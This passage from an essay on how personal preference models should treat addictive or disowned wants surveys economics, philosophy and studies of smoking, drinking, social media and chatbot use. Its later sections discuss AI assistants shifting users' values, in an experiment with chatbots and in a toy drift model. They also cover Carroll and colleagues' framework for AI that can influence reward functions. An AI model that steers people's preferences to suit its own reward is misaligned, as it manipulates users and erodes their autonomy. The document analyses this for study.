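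Aspirants seek correction, so a model can look for that as well as for enjoyment or a confident statement of values. Dana listens to recordings of pieces she can't play and asks her teacher what she is missing, but she doesn't think the betting app has some deeper quality that she is failing to appreciate. A person who studies poker as a craft might think that about poker, so the distinction isn't simply a prejudice against gambling.

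It can't settle Owen's case, however, because he may also be working toward a value he can't yet feel, hoping prayer will eventually make him the man his church describes. Elsa's cult could tell new members that their doubts show how much they still have to learn. People can aspire to things that are bad for them, and their experience along the way may be much like Dana's with the cello.

### When a number replaces the value

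The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes something like the reverse of aspiration in *Value Capture* (2024). A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate their decisions. For example, someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring mainly about steps.

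In value capture, people often embrace the number, so it differs from a captured want despite the similar name. Nguyen objects even when nobody forces the number on them. He thinks they lose the chance to fit their values to their own lives, and adopt a standard that an institution or company simplified to work for everybody.

Dana disowns the betting, so her cello practice is a better example of value capture. Suppose she logs it in an app that awards points for minutes played and shows how many days in a row she has practised. She took up the cello to make music, but after a year with the app she chooses easy pieces that fill the time and has stopped playing duets with a friend because the app doesn't count them. She is proud of her score, and her practice data look better than ever.

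A preference model could miss this, or even cause it. If the model measures Dana's love of music as seven evenings out of ten, and congratulates her when the figure rises, it gives her another simple number to adopt.

But a score can also help someone who aspires. Early on, the count of days might get Dana to practise until the music itself is enough. If she catches flu and the count returns to zero, but she goes back to the cello as soon as she feels better, the count was probably a support. If she loses interest instead, it may have become her reason for practising.

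### Wants that someone engineered

Companies can have strong reasons to shape what people want, and courts have begun to consider when companies are liable for the results. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and this had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

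The verdict is not final. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies filed appeals in July, which appear to be still pending. A second trial was due to test two teenagers' claims, but Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with them, and Snap was finalising a settlement during jury selection in early November, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits remain.

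Much of the dispute concerns what the woman was addicted to. American law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. Meta replied that she was addicted to other people's content and not to its platforms, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. A preference model would face a similar question about whether Dana simply loves football or is responding to the way the app presents it. It could get some evidence by turning off the notifications and seeing how much she still wanted to bet.

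Negligence doesn't require an intention to addict anyone, although Allcott and colleagues describe the companies as liable for "deliberately designing addictive social media platforms". The jury only had to find that the companies had been careless and that this had contributed to the woman's harm. It didn't have to decide whether her desire to use the platforms was really her own.

The European Union's AI Act regulates some methods of influence directly. Franklin and colleagues cite the 2021 draft, which would have banned subliminal techniques that distort behaviour and cause harm. The final ban, which has applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A technique is banned only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely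 to cause, significant harm. The system's provider need not have intended this effect.

This wording fits a single bad decision better than a slow change in what someone wants. If an AI system spent a year making Dana keener on betting, she might fully understand each bet when she placed it. It would be hard to identify any single bet that she wouldn't have placed without the system's influence.

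### When the model helps to produce what it reads

An AI system may shift someone's priorities without anyone intending it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) tested this in an experiment with 200 American adults. Participants read, one at a time, three real dilemmas that people had posted online. One person, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

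Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. A control group of 50 read a fixed text, also written by AI, that restated the dilemma's considerations.

The main measure was how much more weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. They rated each item from 1 to 6. After the conversations, the balance had moved toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than in the control group. On average, people who had leaned slightly toward social values now leaned slightly toward personal ones. Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while concern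 for others hardly fell.

By the end of the third dilemma, which participants worked through without AI, the difference from the control group was close to zero. A typical session lasted 29 minutes, so the effect probably faded within minutes. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may explain some of the shift.

Rahman and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Teng and colleagues, who instructed a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. Five minutes of conversation changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral conversations had no effect. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. In Rahman and colleagues' own experiment, people's opinions of the AI didn't predict how far their values shifted. Users' impressions of an assistant may therefore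 be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

Even a brief shift matters if a model measures preferences while it lasts. Suppose Dana normally scores −0.4 on this scale, leaning toward other people. Every Friday she plans her week with an assistant, the conversation raises her score by 0.4 for a few minutes, and the assistant records her priorities at the end. It records 0 and schedules a little more practice and a little less time with friends. Suppose also that living by this plan moves her normal score a tenth of the way toward the recorded one:

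new score = old score + 0.1 × (recorded score − old score)

Each recorded score is 0.4 above her previous normal score, so her normal score rises by 0.04 a week and reaches zero after ten weeks. A temporary effect has become a lasting change, even though each reading was accurate when the assistant took it. The assistant didn't need an incentive to influence her, although some ways of training AI create one.

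The one-tenth figure is invented, and nobody has shown that this happens with real assistants. But Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour and preferences shape each other, and that people tend to prefer activities that are easier for them. An assistant that plans someone's week affects both what they do and how easy it is. If the effect fades as quickly as it did in the experiment, the assistant could avoid this drift by asking Dana about her priorities the next morning. It should also record what it suggested to her, because otherwise it may later mistake its own influence for her independent choice.

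### Free beginnings and forced ones

Judging preferences by their history works poorly for addictions that begin freely. The rational planner in Becker and Murphy's theory starts betting in a miserable year, knowing what will follow. More commonly, a man may start smoking at 25 after reading the health warning on the packet. Nobody tricks him, and he watches the habit grow without resisting it. If a model followed every preference that formed this way, it would keep ordering his cigarettes even after he had tried ten times to quit.

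One could reply that he agreed to smoke but not to lose the ability to stop. That is true of many smokers, but some knew about that risk too. For them, the case against ordering the cigarettes has to rest on what they think now and how much control they have left.

Many good tastes, by contrast, fail Christman's 1991 test. A pianist might have spent years fighting parents who threatened her when she wouldn't practise, yet now be unable to imagine her life without music. Her love of the piano fails the test because she noticed how it was developing and resisted. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks instead whether people would feel alienated from a trait if they reflected on how it developed. The pianist can resent the threats and still feel that the music is hers. This is a better result, but it brings the test much closer to endorsement, since her history now matters because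 knowing about it might change what she accepts.

Preferences that arise by chance are even harder to exclude. Dana took up the cello because a neighbour was moving house and gave hers away. Nobody chooses their parents or their first language either, so if we counted only wants whose causes a person had chosen, hardly any would be left. Mele answers that some processes, such as Beth's brainwashing, bypass a person's capacity to think critically about their values, while ordinary upbringing usually leaves room for it. Dana's notifications fall somewhere between the two. She reads them and knows exactly what they are for, but they arrive when she is tired and least likely to think.

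A suspicious history is therefore a better reason to ask the user about a preference than to discount it. A model that discounted every preference shaped by outside influence would also block changes that people have every right to make. A preference model could instead tell Dana that most of her bets come within minutes of a notification, and ask whether she wants to keep getting the notifications. It could also tell her how much of her teacher's early praise was flattery, though she would probably keep practising.

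## Evidence that people disown their cravings

Asking Dana about her betting makes sense because she wishes she could stop. How often a personal preference model needs to ask such questions depends on how many people are like her. If nearly everyone accepts the wants they act on, a model could follow behaviour and treat Dana as a rare exception. Researchers can survey people to find out, but saying that you want to quit requires no sacrifice. Economists have therefore also looked for people who will pay for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts their own later choices.

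### Planning one thing and doing another

Economists often explain reversals like Dana's by present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate rewards. In the usual formula, a person at time t tries to maximise

U_t + β(δU_{t+1} + δ²U_{t+2} + …)

U is the person's welfare in each period. δ is the ordinary discount for each period of waiting, and β is an extra discount on everything in the future. (δ and β had different meanings in earlier formulas.) When β is 1, the person plans consistently, as in Becker and Murphy's theory, and any lower value means the person has present bias.

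Suppose that betting at midnight gives Dana 6 units of excitement at once, followed by a loss of 8 units the next morning, in money and regret. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.7. At breakfast the day before, the excitement and the loss are both in the future, so betting is worth 0.7 × (6 − 8), or −1.4, and she plans not to bet. At midnight only the loss is still in the future. Betting is now worth 6 − 0.7 × 8, or 0.4, so she bets, even though she has learned nothing new since breakfast.

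Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect, so an impatient person can do themselves a lot of harm without ever disowning what they do. Let β be 1 and δ be 0.7, and let breakfast, midnight and the next morning be one period apart. Betting is again worth 0.4 at midnight. At breakfast it is worth 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, which is still positive, so Dana is already planning to bet.

*Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) adds present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. It distinguishes naive people, who expect to keep to their plans, from sophisticated people, who know that they won't. If Dana were sophisticated, she might pay for something that made betting less rewarding. A consistent planner never would, because she makes only the bets she planned, and it would make those less rewarding.

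Nicotine gum makes it easier not to smoke, so any smoker who wants to quit might buy it. But in one study that Gruber and Köszegi describe, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit. This penalty made smoking worse without making abstinence any easier, so it is hard to see why a consistent planner would adopt it.

### What cigarette prices can't settle

Becker and colleagues found that cigarette sales fell in the year before a price rise, and took this as evidence that smokers plan ahead. Gruber and Köszegi doubted that smokers could have known about the rises so early, because only 8 of the 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 became law at least a year before they took effect. The original result also reversed when Gruber and Köszegi allowed for each state's long-term trend.

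They devised a better test, using the months between when a state passed a cigarette tax increase and when it took effect. Their data came from birth certificates, which in most states recorded how much the mother smoked from 1989 on. With about 4 million births a year, they could follow smoking month by month. Mothers smoked less once an increase had become law, even though cigarettes didn't yet cost more. Pregnant women aren't typical smokers, but the result is good evidence that at least some smokers look ahead.

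A smoker with present bias who expects to smoke less next year has less reason to keep up the habit now, just as a consistent planner does, so cutting back early doesn't show that smokers are consistent. Gruber and Köszegi found that their model and Becker and Murphy's made such similar predictions about prices that their data couldn't distinguish them. But the two models imply very different policies. If smokers are consistent planners, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to others. If smokers have present bias, a tax can also help them do what they planned, and Gruber and Köszegi estimated that the best tax would then be at least a dollar a pack higher.

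One source of evidence for inconsistency is what smokers expect of themselves. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the predictions had little relation to what happened. Five years later, 74% of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue.

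Failed attempts to quit are weaker evidence, because a consistent planner might try stopping just to find out how hard it is. But American smokers in the early 1990s tried to quit about once every eight and a half months on average, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. Gruber and Köszegi think it implausible that people learn this so slowly.

### When a cue takes over

Present bias should tempt Dana whenever a bet is available, but some nights are much harder for her than others. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) proposed a model that allows for this variation, in which a person is always in either a cold mode or a hot mode. In the cold mode they choose what they most prefer, which may or may not be the drug, while in the hot mode they take the drug regardless of what they prefer.

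The chance of entering the hot mode depends on how much the person has used the drug before, which cues they happen to meet, and how they choose to live. For example, it is higher if they go to a party than if they stay at home. People in the model know this and plan around it. They can enter rehabilitation, which guarantees abstinence for a while but is expensive and unpleasant.

Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, base the hot mode partly on Robinson and Berridge's work on wanting and liking. On their account, repeated drug use distorts the dopamine system's forecasts of reward, so the forecast that a cue triggers far exceeds the pleasure that follows. Careful thought can override the forecast, but not always in time. Bernheim and Rangel therefore call some drug use a literal mistake, but accept that the same person may use the drug rationally on other days.

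A person's overall rate of use doesn't show how much of it is a mistake. Suppose a cue puts Dana into the hot mode, in which she always bets, on 60% of nights, and she chooses to bet on a quarter of the others. She then bets on 70% of nights (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7) and would disown most of that betting. She would also bet on 70% of nights if the hot mode occurred on only 20% of them and she chose to bet on five-eighths of the others, but then she would have chosen most of her betting.

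Besides the neuroscience, Bernheim and Rangel point to what people with addictions do when they are calm. Some have themselves locked into treatment facilities because they don't trust themselves to resist the cravings they expect. Others take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. People relapse less often if they move somewhere new after quitting, which may be why so many veterans stayed off heroin after leaving Vietnam. But not everyone who enters a clinic wants to quit. Bernheim and Rangel mention experienced users who go through detoxification to make their next high stronger.

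The two explanations of Dana's betting suggest different kinds of help. If she has present bias, she is still weighing costs at midnight, and an immediate fee of 1 would lower the value of betting from 0.4 to −0.6 and stop her. If she is in the hot mode, she will bet anyway and also lose the fee. So Bernheim and Rangel warn that taxes on addictive goods can backfire, and they consider removing cues more promising. But the hot mode is a simplification, because people can resist even strong cravings, as the pilots who stayed sober to keep their jobs presumably did.

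### Smokers who say they want to quit

Most smokers say they want to quit. Bernheim and Rangel cite figures showing that in 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported a similar pattern for 2022, when about 68% of adult smokers wanted to quit and 53% had tried in the past year, but only about 9% had recently succeeded.

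The two-thirds of smokers who say they want to quit may not all disown their desire to smoke. Some may object only to the expense and harm. A man who would happily smoke for the rest of his life if cigarettes were cheap and harmless has a good reason to quit, but he may have nothing against the desire itself. A safer source of nicotine might suit him better than help in losing the craving. Other smokers may say they want to quit because they are tired of other people's disapproval, or because it seems the right thing to tell a health survey. Gruber and Köszegi also caution that stated wishes to quit can mean several things.

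The answers also depend on timing. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) surveyed smokers on Mindanao, in the Philippines, before offering some of them a commitment device. About 72% of those later offered the device wanted to quit at some point in their lives, but only 18% wanted to quit now. Present bias could produce this gap by always making it seem better to quit later. But some smokers may also have sensible reasons to wait, such as a stressful job that ends in the spring.

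The offer was a savings account run by a local bank. Smokers deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back without interest. If they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity. A consistent planner would have no use for such an account. Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed up. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

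The offer helped. Twelve months after it, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposit at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, including those who turned it down, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, an increase of more than a third. The money may not explain the whole effect, because a bank employee visited most clients every week to collect their deposits. J-PAL, a research network that summarised the trial, notes that nobody knows how much the visits contributed.

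Refusing a commitment device is poor evidence that someone endorses a habit, and some of the 89% who declined the account may have wanted to quit. Of those who signed, 66% failed and lost their deposits, so a smoker who wanted to quit but expected to fail had good reason to refuse. So did anyone who couldn't spare the money. Overconfident smokers may have thought they didn't need the account.

### Drinkers who paid to stay sober

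Commitment was more popular among heavy drinkers in Chennai, India. *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers who typically drank three to nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks they visited an office daily and took a breathalyser test. Some received money for arriving sober, and others received similar amounts whether or not they had been drinking. A third group chose one of these arrangements each week for the week ahead.

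More than half of the men with a choice picked the sobriety payments even when those could never exceed the unconditional ones. More than a third still picked them when the unconditional payments were strictly higher. Even if these men arrived sober every day, they gave up about 10% of their daily income for the incentive. Some may have wanted to please the researchers, whom they saw every day, but pleasing them this way was expensive. Schilbach concludes that the men wanted to make their future drinking more costly, which Becker and Murphy's theory can't explain.

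The payments raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But the men's total drinking barely fell, because they mostly moved it to later in the day. Being sober for longer still seems to have been worth something to them, since they saved over 50% more at the office than men who received similar payments unconditionally.

These men clearly wanted to drink less before the visit, but the payments did nothing to discourage drinking in the evening, so the trial can't show whether they wanted to give that up too. If one of them asked an assistant for help staying sober and it tried to stop him drinking altogether, it would be going beyond his request.

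Researchers can also study whether people disown their cravings by giving them a drug that weakens craving and asking whether they miss the craving. In a 2025 trial led by the psychologist Christian Hendershot, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment took either a placebo or semaglutide, a medicine for diabetes and weight loss. Over nine weeks, semaglutide reduced craving and how much participants drank on the days they drank, but not how many days they drank. A craving score measures how strong and frequent someone's urges are, so it does not show whether the person is glad to lose them. Frankfurt's willing addict would be sorry to lose them and might stop taking the medicine. To distinguish these reactions, researchers could ask participants whether they would take the craving back if they could.

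### An experiment on social media

The most detailed evidence that people disown their cravings comes from research on smartphone use. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads, and installed an app on their phones that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% didn't want to change it.

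To test for habit formation, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39%. After the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less, or about 8%, over the three weeks after that. If social media were not habit-forming, the effect should have disappeared when the payments ended.

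Participants had learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began. Someone who planned ahead in the way Becker and Murphy describe would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Participants' response was only 12% of what full attention to the habit would predict, and it may have been zero. Yet they correctly predicted that the payments would have lasting effects. They seem to have understood the habit without taking it into account when deciding how much to use their phones.

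To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people usually could not remove one in the moment. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89% of those who had it did, according to a 2026 policy brief by Allcott and colleagues that revisits the experiment. The original paper reports that 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

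Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. When choosing between a fixed sum and payments for cutting down, 24% said they valued the payments more because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less.

Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes accept a commitment device out of confusion or to please researchers. They think this is less likely in their study because participants kept using their limits for weeks, and those who used them most also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. But the surveys had walked participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so simply adding the tool to a phone would probably have had a smaller effect.

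Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how much of people's use came from self-control problems. The limits directly cut use by 22 minutes a day. Using an app less today also weakens the desire to use it tomorrow, and with this effect included, the model's estimate of the long-run reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including how the habit fades. It rose when the researchers adjusted for differences between their volunteers and American adults generally.

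Participants varied widely around this average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes a day for 13%. A preference model that cut everyone's social media by a third would be far too strict with some users and too lenient with others.

People can still be better off with social media than without it, even given the 31% figure. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, based on a loss of $4.62 per person every three weeks. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, which is the amount people would pay for something beyond what it costs them. The drivers in Chennai may likewise have wanted to drink less at certain times without wanting to give up alcohol entirely.

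Cutting down brought only modest benefits. Participants in both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones for longer than they meant to. People who were paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better, but their happiness, anxiety and depression didn't measurably change. The experiment also began six years ago, early in the COVID-19 pandemic and before short videos became as popular as they are now, and its participants were adults with an average age of 34.

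### People who try to leave AI chatbots

Some people say on online forums that they have lost control of their chatbot use, a possibility that Kirk and colleagues' trial of friendly AI didn't test. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. The largest group had become absorbed in fictional worlds they created with a chatbot. Others had become emotionally attached to a chatbot, and a few couldn't stop asking it questions.

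Only 197 of the 334 entries described symptoms, and 45 of those described relapse, which the study defines as being unable to cut down voluntarily. Some of these accounts closely resemble Dana's. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but couldn't stop using it.

Stopping outright had mixed results, with 13 of the 28 entries that rated it describing it as helpful. People who had been absorbed in roleplay had more success with replacements such as writing stories or drawing, which 18 of 19 entries described as helpful. The samples are small, and people who found something that worked may have been more eager to write about it. But the pattern fits Pickard's advice to ask what a drug does for someone, since writing stories replaces part of what the chatbot gave these users.

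Teenagers tell similar stories. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines 318 Reddit posts by self-described 13- to 17-year-olds who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Many had started using it for comfort or creative play, and later described lost sleep, worse schoolwork and relapses after trying to stop. Those who quit often did so after noticing the harm or becoming busier offline. Others left because the company's restrictions had made the chatbot less appealing.

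Some researchers object to calling this addiction. Shen and colleagues report the criticism that there is too little evidence of harm or of people being unable to function normally. Namvarpour and colleagues add that existing questionnaires borrow from research on drug abuse, and that heavy use isn't harmful unless it causes distress or impairment. Shen and colleagues reply that the posts contain concrete examples of harm. These examples are fair evidence that such cases exist, but they can't show how common they are. Both studies found their posts by searching for words such as "addiction", so they were bound to find people who felt addicted.

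A larger study found that people can have mixed feelings about AI companions. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 posts that an AI classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. The posts described companions as a source of comfort and a place to practise difficult conversations, but also as a replacement for friends. People who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilty or grieved when they lost it. A teenager could reasonably want to keep the comfort but lose the urge to open the app during lessons.

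If a user keeps deleting a chatbot app, reinstalling it and saying that she wishes she hadn't, a preference model should be able to count that as a reason to check what she wants, whether or not chatbot addiction is a real disorder or a clinician would diagnose her with it.

### Is there a rational person underneath?

In a 2016 article, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to an assumption behind much of this research. They argue that economists who study people's mistakes often imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and then try to work out what that agent would choose without the shell. Infante and his colleagues think psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent.

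In their cafeteria example, people choose whichever dessert is displayed most prominently, so someone might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Wanting cake more when it is in front of you isn't an error of reasoning. A person with perfect information, intelligence and self-control might still want cake more when it is at the front, so correcting their mistakes might not uncover one true preference.

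Bernheim and Rangel's cold mode is open to this objection, because a person in the cold mode chooses what they most prefer. Dana's calm choices may also vary with her mood or with the friend she last spoke to. If so, there may be no single preference for the hot mode to override. The objection also applies to the estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which treats the amount people would choose in advance as what they really want and any use beyond that as a problem.

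The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can try to correct for people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. They only have to judge that some influences, such as a false belief, make a person's choice a worse guide to what is good for them. If Dana bets because she has misread the odds, we can discount that bet without supposing that there is a perfectly rational Dana inside her.

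Bernheim and Rangel can also point to a specific fault. They see the brain's quick forecasts and its slower reasoning as two ways of predicting what will be rewarding, not as two selves with different preferences, and they argue that drugs corrupt one of them. This reply works well for cocaine but less well for betting, which, as Holton and Berridge noted, isn't known to affect the dopamine system in the same way.

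Some of the evidence hardly depends on assuming an inner agent. The 31% comes from a model of how people would behave without self-control problems, but the 78% who kept binding limits on their phones chose those limits themselves, as did the drivers who gave up money to be paid only when sober. Infante and his colleagues could accept that all these people wanted the restrictions when they chose them, and still deny that they really wanted them when the restrictions took effect.

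## Which moment's preferences should count

If the drivers in Chennai wanted their restrictions in advance but not when they felt like a drink, a personal preference model would have to choose which wish to follow. A person's preferences can also conflict across decades. John, the drinker whom Henden interviewed, seems to have seen alcohol differently at 26, at 50 and after eleven years of sobriety. A model that had served him throughout would have had to choose among those three views.

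The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values. Becoming a parent is the usual example, and becoming addicted seems to be another. Paul also thinks people can't know what some experiences are like until they have had them, so they can't tell beforehand how much they will value the result. They could find out how other people felt afterwards, but Paul argues that anyone who decided this way would defer to other people's values and be alienated from their own choice. The same objection applies to a model that uses the records of similar users to predict what Dana will want next year.

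The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) is less pessimistic in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He accepts that people shouldn't infer their future values directly from sparse statistics, but thinks they can still reach a justified estimate. They must then decide what to do when the estimate shows that their future values will conflict with their current ones.

### Asking people afterwards

One could ask people later whether they are glad of the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it affects would judge, after ideal reflection, that it left them better off.

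Paul and Sunstein later noticed a problem, which Pettigrew (2022) illustrates in *Nudging for changing selves*. Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but only because it changed the values that would have led him to reject it.

Sometimes the later self's preferences can't settle which choice is better. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they don't. Whatever they choose, they will wish they had chosen differently. Bykvist concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what is prudent. On that view, a Dana who never started betting might disapprove of the betting life, but that disapproval would not count against it.

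Pettigrew shows that asking people both before and after can fail too, although it seems safer. He invents values for two people who are deciding whether to adopt. Each would keep their current values if they stayed child-free.

| | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
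| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers adopting at both times, even though it leads to a life worth 12 to them when they could have had one worth 120. Harmful habits can follow the same pattern. In Becker and Murphy's theory, a person might prefer using to abstaining at every stage of a decline.

### Giving each self some weight

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of the whole group, using a weighted average of what the different selves value. If the present self takes three-quarters of the weight and gives the later self a quarter, the happy parent's value for adopting is

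¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

This is more than the 12 for staying child-free, so the happy parent should adopt. For the unhappy parent, adopting totals 99 and staying child-free totals 120, so that person should not adopt.

The present self also sets the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly constrains them. He suggests that people may reasonably give more weight to selves who share their memories and values, and that they don't have to give any to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. He adds that they may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. Dana has gambled with money she once saved for a better cello, so on this view she has a reason to give some weight to what she wanted when she saved it.

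But the answer can still depend on when someone asks. Suppose that a session of some activity is worth −10 to Dana before it has changed her and +4 afterwards, while abstaining is always worth 0. If she always gives her present self three-quarters of the weight, her value for a session is

before the change: ¾ × (−10) + ¼ × 4 = −6.5

after the change: ¾ × 4 + ¼ × (−10) = 0.5

She would refuse to start and, once she had changed, refuse to stop. Giving every day of her life equal weight would remove this bias towards the present. But a change that lasted for decades would win simply because it lasted so long, since the later selves need only five-sevenths of the weight to outvote the earlier ones.

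The method also requires a common scale for the values of different selves. If a stronger craving made a session worth +40 after the change, Dana's value for starting would rise from −6.5 to 2.5, and the method would favor starting because the app was more addictive.

Pettigrew's account of temptation gives a reason for a preference model not to follow cravings. Economists often describe temptation as a brief change in preferences, but he objects that someone whose preferences had simply changed would feel no conflict. He imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and fear is interfering with them. In a second example, Brenda's values really do change. She converts after days of standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and asks for a priest when a car crash leaves her dying.

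If Dana still thinks at midnight that she shouldn't bet, she is like Bill, and the model has no separate midnight values to weigh. This reasoning helps less with Jake, the cocaine user in Pickard's hardest case, because his values seem to have changed as much as Brenda's.

A model that serves Dana also needs an estimate of the weights she uses. Pettigrew suggests that an outsider could base one on what she says, what she has chosen before, and what similar people say and choose. He would allow a nudge only if her weighted values favoured it both before and after. If she has never thought about the weights, the outsider needs strong evidence of how she would set them. He thinks a government that nudged her without that evidence would be abusing its power to shape her ends. He suggests that the same may be true of any actor with great power over her life. An assistant that plans her evenings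 could well be such an actor.

### A model in which rewards can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem from the AI system's side. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decision-making. At each step in this process, the AI observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, trying to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, never changes in this process.

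Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of cognitive states, θ, which cover anything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, a, that the AI can take
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state
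- a reward function, R_θ, for each cognitive state

The transition rule covers θ as well as s, so the AI's actions can change how the person judges those actions. Carroll and colleagues say that the AI influences someone if that person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

In a small example, an assistant either prompts Dana to do a session each evening or does nothing. A prompt always leads to a session, and by the next evening her reward function has changed. An evening without a prompt changes it back. Her original reward function gives every session −10, including those she would enjoy at the time, and the changed one gives every session +4.

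No policy is best under both reward functions, so someone has to choose which function to judge each evening by. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. The table applies them to Dana, for a plan of at least four evenings.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | If the assistant meets her before the change | If it meets her after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her evaluation each evening | Prompts every evening | Prompts every evening |
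| Final reward | Her evaluation at the end | Prompts every evening | Prompts every evening |
| Initial reward | Her evaluation at the start | Never prompts | Prompts every evening |
| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations she would have had without the AI | Never prompts | Prompts once, then stops |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her evaluation each evening, but the AI may not influence her | Never prompts | Never prompts |
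| Myopic reward | Her evaluation this evening, ignoring the future | Never prompts | Prompts every evening |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Both evaluations, each of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Never prompts | Never prompts |

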